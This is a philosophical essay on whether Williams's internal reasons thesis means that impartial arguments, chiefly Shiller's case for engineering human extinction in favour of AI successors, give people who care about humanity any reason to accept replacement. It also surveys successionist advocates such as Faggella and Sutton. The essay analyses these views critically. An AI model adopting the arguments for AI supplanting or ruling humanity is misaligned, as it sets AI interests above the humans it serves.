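# Williams's Internal Reasons Thesis and Impartial Reasons to Accept Human Replacement

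## What is the impartial case for replacing humanity with AI?

The English moral philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what they already care about. If this claim, known as the internal reasons thesis, is true, showing that an action would make the world better does not by itself give anyone a reason to do it.

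The thesis bears on the debate about whether artificial minds should one day replace humanity, which has recently spread from philosophy journals to AI companies. Those in favour often argue impartially. They count everyone's good equally, human or not, and conclude that AIs with better lives than ours should replace us. Many people who hear this argument care about humanity in particular and want it to continue. No published work seems to apply Williams's thesis to the question of whether they have any reason to accept the conclusion, although the thesis and human replacement each have their own literature.

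Replacement, or succession, means that humanity ends and AI systems take its place. It differs from a future in which people turn into something else. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many technologists hope to merge with machines or upload their minds to computers, and that many of them strongly object to building separate artificial minds that would displace us. One can also want new and superior beings to live alongside humanity, though Torres doubts that such coexistence would last.

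Views on human extinction fall into three families. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only insofar as the process of dying out causes suffering or cuts lives short. On further-loss views, it is also bad because of what the world would lack afterwards, such as future happy lives, art or science. On pro-extinctionist views, the world would in some way be better without humanity, though most people who hold this view condemn any violent route to extinction. The impartial case for replacement fits awkwardly among these views, because someone who regrets extinction only for the loss of future well-being would have no such loss to regret if artificial beings would have more well-being than we would.

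### Shiller's argument

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), set the case out in steps. Slightly rearranged, they run as follows.

1. If we can make the lives of future generations much better, and it would cost us comparatively little, we should do it, even if this changes who will exist.
2. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way we wish, consciousness included.
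3. We will be able to leave out much of what spoils human lives, such as ageing, illness, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy. Artificial beings could therefore have significantly better lives than human beings.
4. The land, energy and raw materials that keep human beings alive would do more good in sustaining artificial beings.
5. Humanity could die out gently, at comparatively little cost to anyone alive.
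6. So, once such beings are possible, we should engineer our own extinction and give the resources to them.

Premise 1, which Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle, is the moral premise. It is impartial because it concerns how well future lives go, whoever has them. Premises 2 to 5 are mainly empirical, although premise 2 also depends on the philosophy of mind and premise 3 on a view of what makes a life good. The argument also needs a second impartial assumption, not listed among the premises, that artificial beings count among the "future generations" on the same terms as human children. Without it, premise 1 would only require us to improve the lives of our human descendants. Shiller holds that artificial beings do count, because it is morally irrelevant whether our progeny are made of silicon or come from our bodies.

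Shiller argues for premise 1 from a principle that most people already accept, rather than from a theory of what we owe to the future. The principle is that we should not make ourselves better off if later generations lose far more as a result. Heavy carbon emissions are an example. A different climate policy would lead different people to meet and have children, so most of those who suffer from the emissions would not have existed without them. If their lives are worth living, the emissions have not left them worse off. Yet the emissions still seem wrong. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Shiller concludes that since the wrong cannot consist in lowering the well-being of particular people, it must consist in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. A generation that could create a much better future and declines to do so makes that same choice.

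Someone might reply that emitting actively does something to the future, while failing to improve it merely allows a worse one. Shiller finds the distinction between doing and allowing highly suspect. He adds that nearly every large policy has both good and bad effects on the far future, so anyone who gave weight only to the bad ones would have to reject policies that are good on the whole. This last argument shows only that benefits to the future carry some weight, which could still be much less than harms carry. If so, getting from "do not ruin the future" to "give up your place for a better one" would take much more argument.

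The empirical premises are bold, and the argument would suffer most if premise 2 failed. Shiller assumes that conscious minds can exist in artificial form and argues for this only briefly. If artificial parts can do what neurons do, the right arrangement of them should behave as we do, and there would be considerable pressure to think that it has experiences like ours. *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, raises the possibility that only a tiny subset of the ways of processing information produce consciousness. AIs could then outcompete us without being conscious. The essay also treats AI successors as easier to accept if they are clearly many distinct individuals. An impartial reasoner should take both points seriously, since a world of very capable machines without experiences contains no one whose life goes well, and replacement would then be a total loss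 by the reasoner's own standard.

Premise 5 is a stronger claim than it looks. Shiller rules out suicide and the use of force against the wishes of living people. Each generation could be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have one another and their artificial progeny for company, so they need not feel anguish or loneliness. Beyond these harms, Shiller does not count the end of humanity as itself a loss to people who want humanity to continue, because he sees that wish as an understandable attachment without a weighty justification. A reader who does count it may find that the sacrifice is no longer small. Premise 1 would then not apply, since it covers only improvements that require little sacrifice.

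Shiller considers three objections. The first is that imperfection gives human life its depth. He replies that designers could build the right imperfections into artificial beings, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the best amount of misery. The second is that we should improve human beings instead. He expects designing good lives from scratch to be easier than repairing bodies and minds that nobody designed for repair, and he adds that even perfected humans would need farmland. The third is that humanity adds to the diversity of the world. He replies that artificial beings could be far more varied than we are, and that if the human species does have value of this kind, a token number of people in small communities would preserve it. On this point, then, the argument supports something a little short of extinction.

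Shiller deliberately leaves the strength of his conclusion "ambiguous". He says that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing", but that we might do nothing wrong by declining, and that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave people free to have human children. He allows readers to treat the paper as a *reductio*, an argument whose unacceptable conclusion counts against its premises, but they must then say which premise they reject. He suggests they could argue that artificial minds are impossible or unknowable, that something in human beings is irreplaceable, or that we owe the future very little.

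### Who defends succession

Other people treat replacing humanity as a practical aim. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, runs symposia under the title "Worthy Successor". In a passage reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he says the moral aim of advanced AI should be to produce a mind so powerful and wise that we would "gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, decide where life goes next. The stated purpose of his podcast, whose episodes include *Planetary Computation and the Future of Life*, is to ask what comes "after man". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes his keynote at a symposium he held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it for now. He asked whether, if AI could spread the flame much further, with forms of bliss and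 moral value beyond our imagining, we shouldn't let it.

The event shows that the view has organised advocates with an audience inside the companies that build AI. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. The event is weaker evidence for the Vox reporter's conclusion that this is not a fringe view, because those who attended did not necessarily agree with the view, one speaker argued for keeping AI as a tool, and some guests wanted to merge with machines rather than disappear.

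Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by reward), gives a different argument for succession. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that it is inevitable because nobody governs humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things around will in time gain resources and power. The successors might be AIs or augmented humans, so his "succession" is wider than replacement. This argument does not show that the outcome would be good, and Sutton accepts that it could go badly. He judges succession favourably by putting the human standpoint aside and taking "the point of view of the universe". He sees the change from living things that copy themselves to things that intelligent beings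 design as one of four great stages, following dust, stars and planets, and thinks we should be proud of it. He returned to this theme in a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, whose abstract recommends that we embrace the change "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick also used the phrase about the universe, for the principle that no one's good matters more than anyone else's. Sutton argues from the grandeur of the transition rather than from anyone's good, and the transition could be just as grand if the designed beings were miserable. When he suggested that we are free to regard AIs as our offspring, Patel answered that kinship settles little, because the Nazis were human too and we would worry about handing power to a future generation of them.

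The evidence for Google co-founder Larry Page's view is second-hand. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk testified in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that Page had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk was recounting a conversation from about a decade earlier to support his own case.

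In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that people at AI companies who judge acts by the total well-being that results (utilitarians) might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs.

### Kinds of reason

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, while a motivating reason is the consideration for which someone in fact acted. If an engineer works on a successor to humanity because the job is prestigious, prestige is her motivating reason, whether or not anything counts in favour of building the successor. Similarly, *The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes how ideas that belittle humanity can make our replacement seem less tragic to people under strain from conflicting beliefs about AI. That may be why some of them hold the view, but it leaves open whether the view is correct. The question here is whether any of this gives people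 a normative reason, which is what "reason" alone means from now on.

An impartial reason comes from how good an outcome is, counting everyone's good equally. Such reasons can favor other beings over humans. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three books on moral standing, notes that if sentience is what matters, the interests of insects or near-future AIs might outweigh human interests in the aggregate. A partial reason comes from an agent's special relation to someone or something, such as a friend, a family or humanity. *Why I am not a successionist* gives a reason of this kind. It agrees that a definition of moral value requiring biological humans would be hard to justify, but still opposes succession because of a preference for one's own kind, which it compares to preferring one's family over strangers with similar traits.

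A reason can also be real without being decisive. A decisive reason, or set of reasons, is strong enough to settle what the agent should do. If a friend would enjoy a visit, that is a reason to go, but an ill child at home may be a better reason to stay. Shiller claims there is a strong moral reason for replacement but does not call it decisive, so a person could accept his claim and still have sufficient reason, out of loyalty to humanity, to refuse.

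### What "accepting" replacement can mean

People who accept replacement may be doing any of four things. The first is judging that replacement would be the better outcome. A person can judge one possible world better than another without wanting the better one. For example, a mother can believe that a stranger's son would make better use of her savings and still leave them to her own son.

Some people may take consolation in the idea that AI would carry on something of humanity. One researcher from a major AI company told a Vox reporter that human extinction would be all right, because AIs learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) show that one can take this consolation without welcoming extinction. They hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve it. They recommend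 thinking about a successor that could hand down that value, but only if climate change or an incurable virus pushed us to the brink of extinction.

Others mean that they will not resist. Sutton has urged humanity in general not to resist, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. A person can also stop resisting without approving. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who expected AI to rule over us permanently. He said this was "not my preferred outcome", but he saw no alternative, and he most feared that everyone might die. He had resigned himself to humanity losing control, which is a smaller loss than extinction.

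Finally, people may help to bring about replacement. Shiller concludes that we should *engineer* our extinction, and Faggella's project is to define and create a worthy successor.

A reason not to resist human replacement need not be a reason to think it good or to bring it about. If succession were inevitable, that would bear on whether resistance is worth the trouble, but it wouldn't make the outcome better. A thought that would comfort us after an unavoidable loss is no reason to cause the loss. Even the judgement that a world of AIs would be better doesn't by itself establish that we should create one. Shiller uses premise 1 for that step, which is about what we *should* do when we can bring about a better future at little sacrifice.

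A woman might agree that artificial beings could be conscious, that their lives would go better than ours, and that nobody need suffer in the change. But she also loves particular people, and she wants there to be human beings who remember them, speak their languages and carry on what they began. What could make the impartial case a reason for her to accept human replacement?

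## What does Williams mean by an internal reason?

On Williams's view, the impartial case for human replacement gives the woman who loves humanity a reason to accept it only if sound reasoning connects that case with something she already cares about. He first argued for this in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), which begins with an ambiguity in ordinary speech. On what Williams calls the internal interpretation, "She has a reason to accept it" implies that accepting it would serve some motive of hers, and is false if she has no such motive. On the external interpretation, the statement could be true even without one.

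An internal reason is a reason that a person has only because they could reach it by sound deliberation from what already moves them. An external reason would be one that a person has even if they could not reach it that way. Internalism is the view that all reasons for action are internal, and externalism is the view that some are external. Williams uses these labels only for convenience, because he is comparing two ways of understanding statements about reasons. He comes to doubt that external statements are ever true.

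### From desires to sound deliberation

In the simplest version of the internal interpretation, a person has a reason to do something if and only if doing it would serve some desire of theirs. Lord and Plunkett (2017) show its appeal in *Reasons internalism* with a case from the philosopher Mark Schroeder. Ronnie loves dancing, Bradley hates it, and there will be dancing at a party. The dancing seems to be a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley, and the obvious explanation is that they want different things.

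Williams calls this the "sub-Humean" model. People sometimes attribute it to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher who denied that reason alone can produce a motive, but Hume's views were more complex. Williams thinks the model is too simple and improves it with four propositions.

Proposition (i) keeps what is right in the model. Someone has an internal reason only if there is something suitable in their "subjective motivational set", which Williams shortens to S. A person's S is everything in them that can move them to act.

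Under proposition (ii), a member of S gives a person no reason for an action if that member depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to believe that the action would satisfy it. Williams's example is a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, we can explain what he did by giving his reason, and the explanation has the same form as it would have had if the bottle had contained gin. But it is very odd to say that he has a reason to drink petrol, so Williams concludes that he only thinks he has one. His desire to drink what is in the bottle depends on a false belief. His desire for gin does not, but drinking petrol wouldn't satisfy it. He is not irrational, since he acts sensibly given what he believes.

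Externalists can agree with all of this. In *Reasons and motivation*, Parfit (1997) argues that all reasons are external, yet he treats a similar case the same way. Someone who jumps into a canal because of a false belief has a motivating reason but no normative reason to jump. If the canal is frozen and he fails to notice, he has a reason not to jump that he doesn't know about. Internalists and externalists disagree about whether reasons depend on motives, and the gin drinker's mistake does not settle that.

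According to proposition (iii), people can believe they have an internal reason when they don't, as the gin drinker does, and they can have one without knowing it. Sometimes they don't know they have a reason because they don't know some fact. For example, the gin drinker has a reason to leave the bottle alone, because he would want to if he knew what was in it. Williams adds that the unknown fact must bear fairly closely and immediately on what the person does. Otherwise we should say only that they *would* have a reason if they knew the fact. He does not try to say exactly where the line falls.

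People can also be unaware of something in their own S. An unconscious wish gives a person a reason for an action only if the action could answer a deliberative question that arises partly from that wish. If the action only symbolizes what the person unconsciously wants, the wish may explain the action without being a reason for it.

Proposition (iv) is that people can discover their internal reasons by deliberating. Williams adds that the reasons they discover need not be decisive.

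Williams corrects a person's false beliefs but not their bad or missing motives. This needs explaining, because if we may ask what the gin drinker would want if he knew the facts, it seems we could also ask what a selfish man would want if he cared about other people. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, finds the explanation in Williams's later writings. Anyone who deliberates has a general interest in getting the facts and the reasoning right, apart from rare cases in which someone has a special interest in not knowing. Correcting false beliefs therefore serves an interest already in the person's S. Williams does not add a concern for morality, or even for the person's own future, because not everyone who deliberates has these concerns.

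### What belongs to a person's S

Williams often calls the members of S "desires", but he includes many things that we would not normally call desires. S can contain dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties, and projects a person has committed to. For example, it can include a tendency to admire courage, loyalty to a friend, or a plan to restore a wood that will take decades to mature.

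The motives in my S can be directed at anything, so a reason that depends on them need not concern my own benefit. Williams expects most people to have projects that are not egoistic, though readers sometimes mistake internalism for a form of egoism. Queloz (2024) adds in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance* that a project need not be self-centred either. A Romantic artist may insist that he himself create the great work, whereas someone who wants to see a disease cured may not mind who cures it.

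At the end of the 1979 paper, Williams applies this to public goods, which everyone enjoys whether or not they help to provide them. An egoist has no reason to contribute if his contribution would make no difference. Someone with a sense of fairness may well have one, since they can reason that somebody must contribute and that there is no ground for exempting anyone in particular. Williams sees nothing irrational in having this motive, but he also denies that an egoist must be irrational for lacking it: "The trouble with the egoistic person is not characteristically irrationality."

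The woman's wish for human beings to exist after her death can therefore belong to her S, although she will not be there to benefit. A concern for the welfare of every being that can suffer, human or artificial, can also belong to it. Internalism does not favour either motive over the other.

Finlay distinguishes a narrower and a wider reading of S, and how much the thesis rules out depends on which we adopt. On the narrower reading, every member of S resembles a desire in being directed at some result. Williams would then need the disputed psychological theory that only such states, and never a belief alone, can start us toward a new motive. On the wider reading, S also includes bare dispositions to be moved by particular considerations. This risks making the thesis empty, because anyone moved by an argument must already have been disposed to be moved by it. Finlay quotes Parfit's remark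 that no externalist would mind conceding that much.

Williams's text seems to support a reading in between. He includes much more than desires in S, but he describes deliberation as starting from the members of S, and nobody reasons from a mere capacity to be persuaded. If that capacity were enough, anyone an eloquent speaker could talk into accepting replacement would already have a reason to accept it.

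### How deliberation works

In the simple model, a person deliberates by finding the means to an end. Williams thinks that they reason practically when they conclude that they have a reason to do something because it would be the most convenient, economical or pleasant way of getting what they want, and not when they merely discover that one thing would cause another. Other members of their S guide this choice. Two people may want to reach Rome, but one hates flying and the other is short of money, so they have reasons to travel differently.

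Deliberation can also show how to satisfy several motives together, for example by acting on one before another. Someone who wants both to train as a surgeon and to look after a dying parent may work out that the training can wait. If no arrangement would satisfy both motives, the person can consider which matters more. Williams points out that this does not require a single commodity that each motive supplies in some quantity. A person can rank a friendship above a career without measuring both in units of well-being. Weighing, as Williams understands it, therefore differs from the calculation behind an argument like Shiller's, which compares futures by how well the lives in them go.

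Sometimes people know what they want only in outline and have to work out what it would consist in. Williams's example is someone who wants an entertaining evening and has to decide what would make for one. Going to a concert would be the entertaining evening, not a means to it in the way that buying a ticket is a means to hearing the concert. Larger aims often need the same kind of thought. People who want humanity to have a good future, for instance, have to decide what would count as one.

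Finally, imagination can remove desires or create new ones. Someone may favour a development only because they have not pictured clearly enough what it would be like, and may stop wanting it once they do, alone or with other people's help. Williams says that these possibilities are important for politics as well as for individual action, but he gives no example. Replacement would be a good one. An enthusiast who pictures the last human school closing may stop wanting replacement, and someone appalled by the idea may picture the minds that would come afterwards and begin to care how their lives go.

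Deliberation can therefore add members to S or remove them, and Williams warns against thinking of S as fixed. A person's deliberation starts from their present desires, but those desires don't settle what they have reason to do.

Williams accepts that there is no definite answer to how far deliberation can go. Practical reasoning involves trial, discovery and imagination, and he sees "no fixed boundaries" between rational thought and inspiration or conversion. Helping someone imagine an outcome, for example, shades into sweeping them away with rhetoric. Williams regards it as a merit of his theory that it preserves this unclarity. If we are unsure whether a change of heart counts as deliberation, we should be just as unsure whether the person had a reason to make the change. He thinks vagueness is more of a problem for externalists who accuse people of irrationality, because they need to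 say precisely what the irrationality consists in.

This is a fair defence, since ordinary judgements about what people have reason to do are often uncertain too. But it makes the thesis harder to apply. If enough imagination counts as sound deliberation, almost anyone might have some reason to accept almost anything. For some people, it may be indeterminate whether they have reason to accept replacement, even given every fact about what they care about.

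### People who don't want what they need

Internalism is hard to accept when someone has no interest in what they need. Suppose a man needs medicine but consistently and convincingly denies that he cares about his health. If we insist that he has a reason to take it, we may be thinking that at some level he must want to be well. This would still be a claim about an internal reason. But suppose he really has no such wish, no false belief explains why he lacks it, and deliberating from his other motives would not lead him to take the medicine. Williams accepts that the man then has no internal reason to take it. He also stresses that these assumptions are very strong and that we are seldom likely to think we know they are true.

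We can still call the man imprudent, just as we can call other people cruel, selfish or inconsiderate. Williams agrees that such remarks can be sensible even when the person has no reason to change. Lord and Plunkett likewise distinguish judging that someone is cruel from judging that they have a reason to behave differently.

### A necessary condition

Williams returned to the thesis several times, partly because he believed that people had misunderstood it. In *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame* (1995), he asks whether a person could reach the conclusion to do something "by a sound deliberative route" from the motivations they already have. In 2001 he gave the version that *Practical reason* (2006), a chapter of Mark Jenkins's book on Williams, describes as the one he preferred. Put in plain words, it is this:

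> A person has a reason to do something only if a sound deliberative route leads from their S to their doing it.

A sound deliberative route is reasoning that involves no false beliefs and leads from a person's existing motivations to a motive for the action.

The words "only if" make the route a necessary condition for having a reason, but not a *sufficient* one. If there is no such route, there is no reason, but it does not follow that a person has a reason wherever there is a route. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) notes that many readers get this wrong.

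For Williams, not every desire gives a person a good reason to satisfy it. Desires that rest on false beliefs give no reasons, and other desires may not survive deliberation. Critics of internalism like to mention someone who wants to spend a lifetime counting blades of grass and who, they say, has no reason to do so. Williams's formula is compatible with that verdict. An internalist who thinks the desire does give a reason can still call it a very weak one. Lord and Plunkett point out that we can easily mistake a very weak reason for no reason at all, because we would hardly ever mention it.

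However, Williams seems to have believed more than he officially defended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that "desiring to do something is of course a reason for doing it". In the 1979 paper, he is also willing to say that a man has a reason to do something he would want to do if he knew a certain fact, which treats the route as enough.

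The official version can support the conclusion that the woman has no reason to accept replacement much better than the conclusion that she has one. She would have no reason if no sound route led from what she cares about to accepting replacement. If there were such a route, the formula alone would not show that she had a reason, or how strong it was.

### What kind of claim is it?

Philosophers still disagree about what sort of claim Williams was making. Parfit distinguishes the question of what reasons are from the question of which reasons there are, and T. M. Scanlon took Williams to be answering the second. Queloz quotes Scanlon's description of internalism as a "substantive, normative thesis about what reasons we have", and names Parfit among those who have read it the same way. On this reading, internalism competes with claims such as "everyone has a reason to relieve suffering", and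 we can test it by asking whether what it implies about particular people is believable. It would also give people a rule for deciding what to do, which is to count something as a reason only if their own motives support it.

Finlay thinks that Williams was analysing the concept of a reason. On this reading, to say that a fact is a reason for someone to do something is to say that the fact explains why they would be motivated to do it if they deliberated soundly. For example, the fact that a glass contains gin is a reason for a man to drink from it if that fact explains why he would want to drink from it when he was not mistaken or ignorant. If he has better reasons not to drink, the fact still explains a motive to drink, but his other motives outweigh it.

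Finlay supports the reading by noting that we talk about reasons mainly to influence people. Suppose we tell a woman who doesn't care about morality that she would do the right thing if she did care. That puts no pressure on her. But if we tell her that she would do it if she had her facts straight, she has some cause to listen, because she wants to have them straight.

Finlay's reading explains why Williams keeps asking what people come to *believe* when they come to believe they have a reason. It is less convincing as an account of what everyone means by "reason". When people say that a stranger's pain counts in favour of helping, they don't seem to be predicting how anyone would feel after deliberating. If Williams was only explaining what *he* meant by the word, an externalist could agree that no external reasons exist in his sense and keep using the word in another sense.

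Queloz reads the thesis as a description of reasons from outside deliberation, and argues that it cannot be a rule for people deciding what to do. Someone who believes that every human being deserves equal consideration does not think this is true because she wants equality. If she added "and I have a desire for equality" as a premise, she would be misunderstanding her own belief. Similarly, a generous person thinks about what somebody needs rather than about being generous. Williams himself criticised such attention to one's own motives as "moral self-indulgence", so he would hardly have recommended a rule that encouraged it.

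Queloz's solution is that a person's motives can shape their deliberation without being something they think about. He compares motives to eyes, which we need to see but which do not appear in what we see. Williams wrote much the same in 2001. A person who thinks "that is a reason for me" need not think that it is a reason *because of* their S. Having the relevant disposition in one's S just is being disposed to think such thoughts and act on them.

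We notice the connection with S when we take up what Williams called the ethnographic stance. An anthropologist can learn to think as the people around her do, and so grasp what counts as a reason for them, without coming to share their reasons. If the believer in equality looks at herself in the same way, she can see that her reasons depend on dispositions that other people may lack. While she is deciding what to do, though, she rightly thinks about equality and not about herself. Queloz allows that some reasons depend openly on what we want, such as reasons to choose a beach holiday in Sardinia over hiking in Austria.

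The evidence for this reading is strongest in Williams's late work. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he wrote that when people decide what to do, their conviction that it makes sense to act in a certain way expresses their motives, and the motives are not mainly evidence for it. This counts against Finlay's claim that people look to their own motives for evidence of what they would do after sound deliberation. Finlay relies more on the 1979 paper, which describes people considering what would satisfy the members of their S. Finlay and Queloz may each be right about a different period, and Queloz does not insist that Williams had all of this in mind in the 1970s.

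Queloz argues that people who come to see their moral convictions as products of their own dispositions need not lose confidence in them, because the effect depends on what explains the convictions. Williams explained why people value truth for its own sake by showing that doing so serves needs they are sure they have, and this kind of explanation can strengthen a conviction.

The philosopher Brad Hooker raised another worry, that internalism becomes "impotent" if people may deliberate from considerations that seem to hold regardless of what they want. Queloz grants that internalism no longer disqualifies a consideration for seeming objective. But a person still has no reason to do something if no sound route leads to it from their S, however objective the case for it seems to somebody else.

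On this reading, the woman who loves humanity can simply think that these people, their languages and what they have begun are worth continuing. She need not think "I happen to want human beings to continue". A defender of the impartial case can likewise think that everyone's good counts equally. Each thought expresses a motive that the other person may not have.

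## Does Williams's argument against external reasons succeed?

An externalist would say that the woman may have a reason to accept replacement even if nothing she cares about could lead her to it. Williams argues that no claim of this kind is true. His example in *Internal and external reasons* is Owen Wingrave, from a Henry James story. Owen's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life, and all his desires lead him elsewhere. Williams supposes that the family tell Owen there is a reason for him to join. They would not take this back if they learned that no deliberation could lead him from his S to joining, so they must mean that he has an external reason.

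Externalists need not accept every claim that someone has an external reason, and Williams expects them to say that the Wingraves are probably wrong about Owen. Readers also tend to take Owen's side, which makes external reasons seem less plausible than they would in a story about a man who sees no reason to stop tormenting animals. The story therefore illustrates what an external reason would be, but the case against such reasons rests on the argument Williams attaches to it.

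### The argument from explanation

In steps, the argument is roughly this.

1. If a consideration is a reason for someone to do something, that person could do it for that reason, and the reason would then help to explain what they did.
2. An external reason cannot explain an action by itself. If Owen has an external reason to join the army, he already had it when nothing moved him to join.
3. Owen's *belief* that he has such a reason might explain his joining.
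4. Owen does not believe this now. If he came to believe it, he would gain a new motive.
5. An externalist must say that Owen would gain the motive because he had come to believe the claim, and that he would believe it because he was thinking about the matter correctly. The claim must therefore imply that Owen would gain a motive to join if he deliberated correctly, whatever his motives were beforehand.
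6. Deliberation starts from motives that a person already has. If Owen's old motives could lead him by deliberation to the new one, he had an internal reason all along. If they could not, he has nothing to deliberate from.
7. So nobody has an external reason.

The belief in step 3 is about a particular consideration, such as the family's tradition of military honour. People sometimes act in the belief that there is some reason or other, because they trust an adviser or have forgotten what it was, but Williams treats these cases as secondary.

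In step 4, Williams grants the externalist that believing you have a reason brings some disposition to act on it, as long as we leave room for weakness of will. A man who thinks that family honour gives him reasons will also approve of certain things and react to them with certain emotions, and all of this belongs to his S. Once Owen believed his family, he would apparently have an internal reason to join. Williams does not take this to refute externalism, because an external claim could be true before Owen believed it. He concludes only that we cannot find out what the claim means by studying people who already accept it, and must ask how someone could come to accept it.

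Step 5 excludes some of the ways that could happen. A moving speech from Owen's family could give him both the belief and the motive. But the speech might work just as well if the claim were false, so it doesn't help an externalist, who wants Owen to change his mind because he has got something right.

### The charge that "can" changes its meaning

Many commentators have read Williams as giving a shorter argument, which Finlay sets out but rejects as an interpretation. On this reading, a consideration is a reason for someone only if it can motivate them. It can motivate them only if it engages a desire they already have. An external reason would engage no such desire, so there are no external reasons. The second premise is an addition to what Williams wrote, and comes from the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire.

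Critics have attacked this added premise. Jay Wallace points out that motivation is a causal process, and that we cannot settle in advance what can cause what. We may therefore have no general reason to think that reflection alone could not produce a motive. And even if every motive does involve a desire, deliberation might produce a new desire without drawing on any that the person already had.

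A more damaging objection concerns the word "can". Finlay and Mark Schroeder explain it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008). To say that family tradition can motivate Owen is to say that it would do so under certain conditions, and the two premises are plausible under different ones. If the condition is that Owen is fully rational, or fully virtuous, the first premise is close to a platitude, since hardly anyone thinks that a perfectly rational person would ignore a reason. But the second premise becomes doubtful, because Owen might fall short of full rationality by lacking some desire. (Christine Korsgaard objects on similar grounds that Williams assumes, without showing it, that reason alone places no requirements on what we want.) If the condition is instead that Owen deliberates soundly from the S he actually has, the second premise is more plausible,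 but the first now assumes what Williams set out to prove, that Owen has no reason without support from his S.

Cohon (1986), in *Are External Reasons Impossible?*, finds a similar shift in the meaning of "motivates". Williams says that nothing can explain an intentional action "except something that motivates him so to act". This sounds obvious because, in ordinary speech, whatever mental cause makes a person act motivates them. But Step 2 requires a narrower meaning, on which only a member of S can motivate. Williams couldn't use the ordinary meaning instead, because on his own view people can have internal reasons that they don't know about and feel no impulse to act on, and those reasons don't motivate them in the ordinary sense either.

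Cohon also gives examples of people who act on purpose although the action serves nothing in their S. A man packs his usual lunch out of habit, although he plans to eat in a restaurant the next day. A voter chooses a candidate for his forceful personality, although the voter doesn't want him to have the job. A woman calculates compound interest at a certain signal because a hypnotist told her to. These examples threaten Williams's argument less than they seem to. Williams includes patterns of emotional reaction in S, which might cover the voter, and nobody would say that the signal gave the woman a *reason* to calculate interest. Cohon concedes that defending external reasons would require a case in which something outside S moves a person who is clearly acting rationally.

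Her objection to step 6 is stronger. Since Williams leaves the limits of rational deliberation open, he cannot rule out a rational process, perhaps an imaginative one, that produces a motive without starting from an existing one. This vagueness may be harmless in an account of internal reasons, but it is a bigger problem for an argument that external reasons are impossible.

Cohon sees the same difficulty in deciding what S can include. If S can include beliefs, even someone who thinks that reasons can rest on beliefs alone counts as an internalist. If S contains only desires and aims, internalists and externalists really disagree, but Williams's argument is much less convincing.

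Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, objects to step 1, which requires that a person *could* act for the reason. If this means only that the consideration would move the person in some possible situation, it excludes hardly anything, since radical brain surgery could give almost anyone an interest in counting blades of grass. To exclude external reasons, Williams has to add that the consideration would move the person after sound deliberation from their actual S. With that addition, step 1 is internalism itself, so it cannot support internalism.

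Sobel sees no appeal in accepting the weak requirement while rejecting the strong one, because he thinks doing so would tie good reasons to bad deliberation. But people also change in ways that are not deliberation at all. They grow up, fall in love or spend years among people unlike themselves, and some of these changes may help them see things they had missed.

### Reasons as explanations

Finlay reads Williams's thesis as an analysis of the concept of a reason, and thinks the usual objections therefore don't apply to it. He sees the thesis as a revision of Donald Davidson's 1963 view that a person's reasons for an action are the desires and beliefs that cause it, and that giving those reasons therefore explains the action.

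On this version of the argument, if family tradition is a reason for Owen to join the army, it must explain why he would want to join after sound deliberation, and Owen must be able to discover this explanation himself. His evidence must include facts about his own psychology, because he couldn't otherwise know what he would want. But an external reason would have to explain his wanting to join *independently* of anything in his S. No explanation of what a person does can be independent of that person's S, so Owen could never be justified in believing that he had an external reason.

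This version does not rely on the Humean theory of motivation. It works even if S includes beliefs that motivate by themselves and bare dispositions to respond to things. It also explains why Williams can allow, at step 4, that a belief in an external reason would move Owen. Williams is asking whether that belief could be true.

It also explains how Williams deals with the obvious reply that rational people may have a general disposition to do whatever they believe they have reason to do, so that Owen would want to join once he believed his family. Williams answers that this only postpones the problem, since we still don't know what Owen would be believing. Finlay compares the reply to Baron Munchausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The general disposition would work equally well with any belief about reasons. If Owen became convinced that a full moon was a reason to enlist,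 the disposition would make him want to enlist even though the moon was no reason to do so.

As Finlay himself says, the weakest point of this version is its opening claim about meaning. Even if a reason is a kind of explanation, it might explain why *to* do something, or what would be good about doing it. The fact that a stranger is bleeding explains why it would be good to stop and help, whether or not it explains anything that a particular passer-by would want. We could still say that someone stopped for that reason, meaning that what made it good to stop also moved them. Reasons would still be connected to explanations, but the connection would not exclude external reasons. Finlay favours this alternative, and it seems at least as natural as the meaning he finds in Williams.

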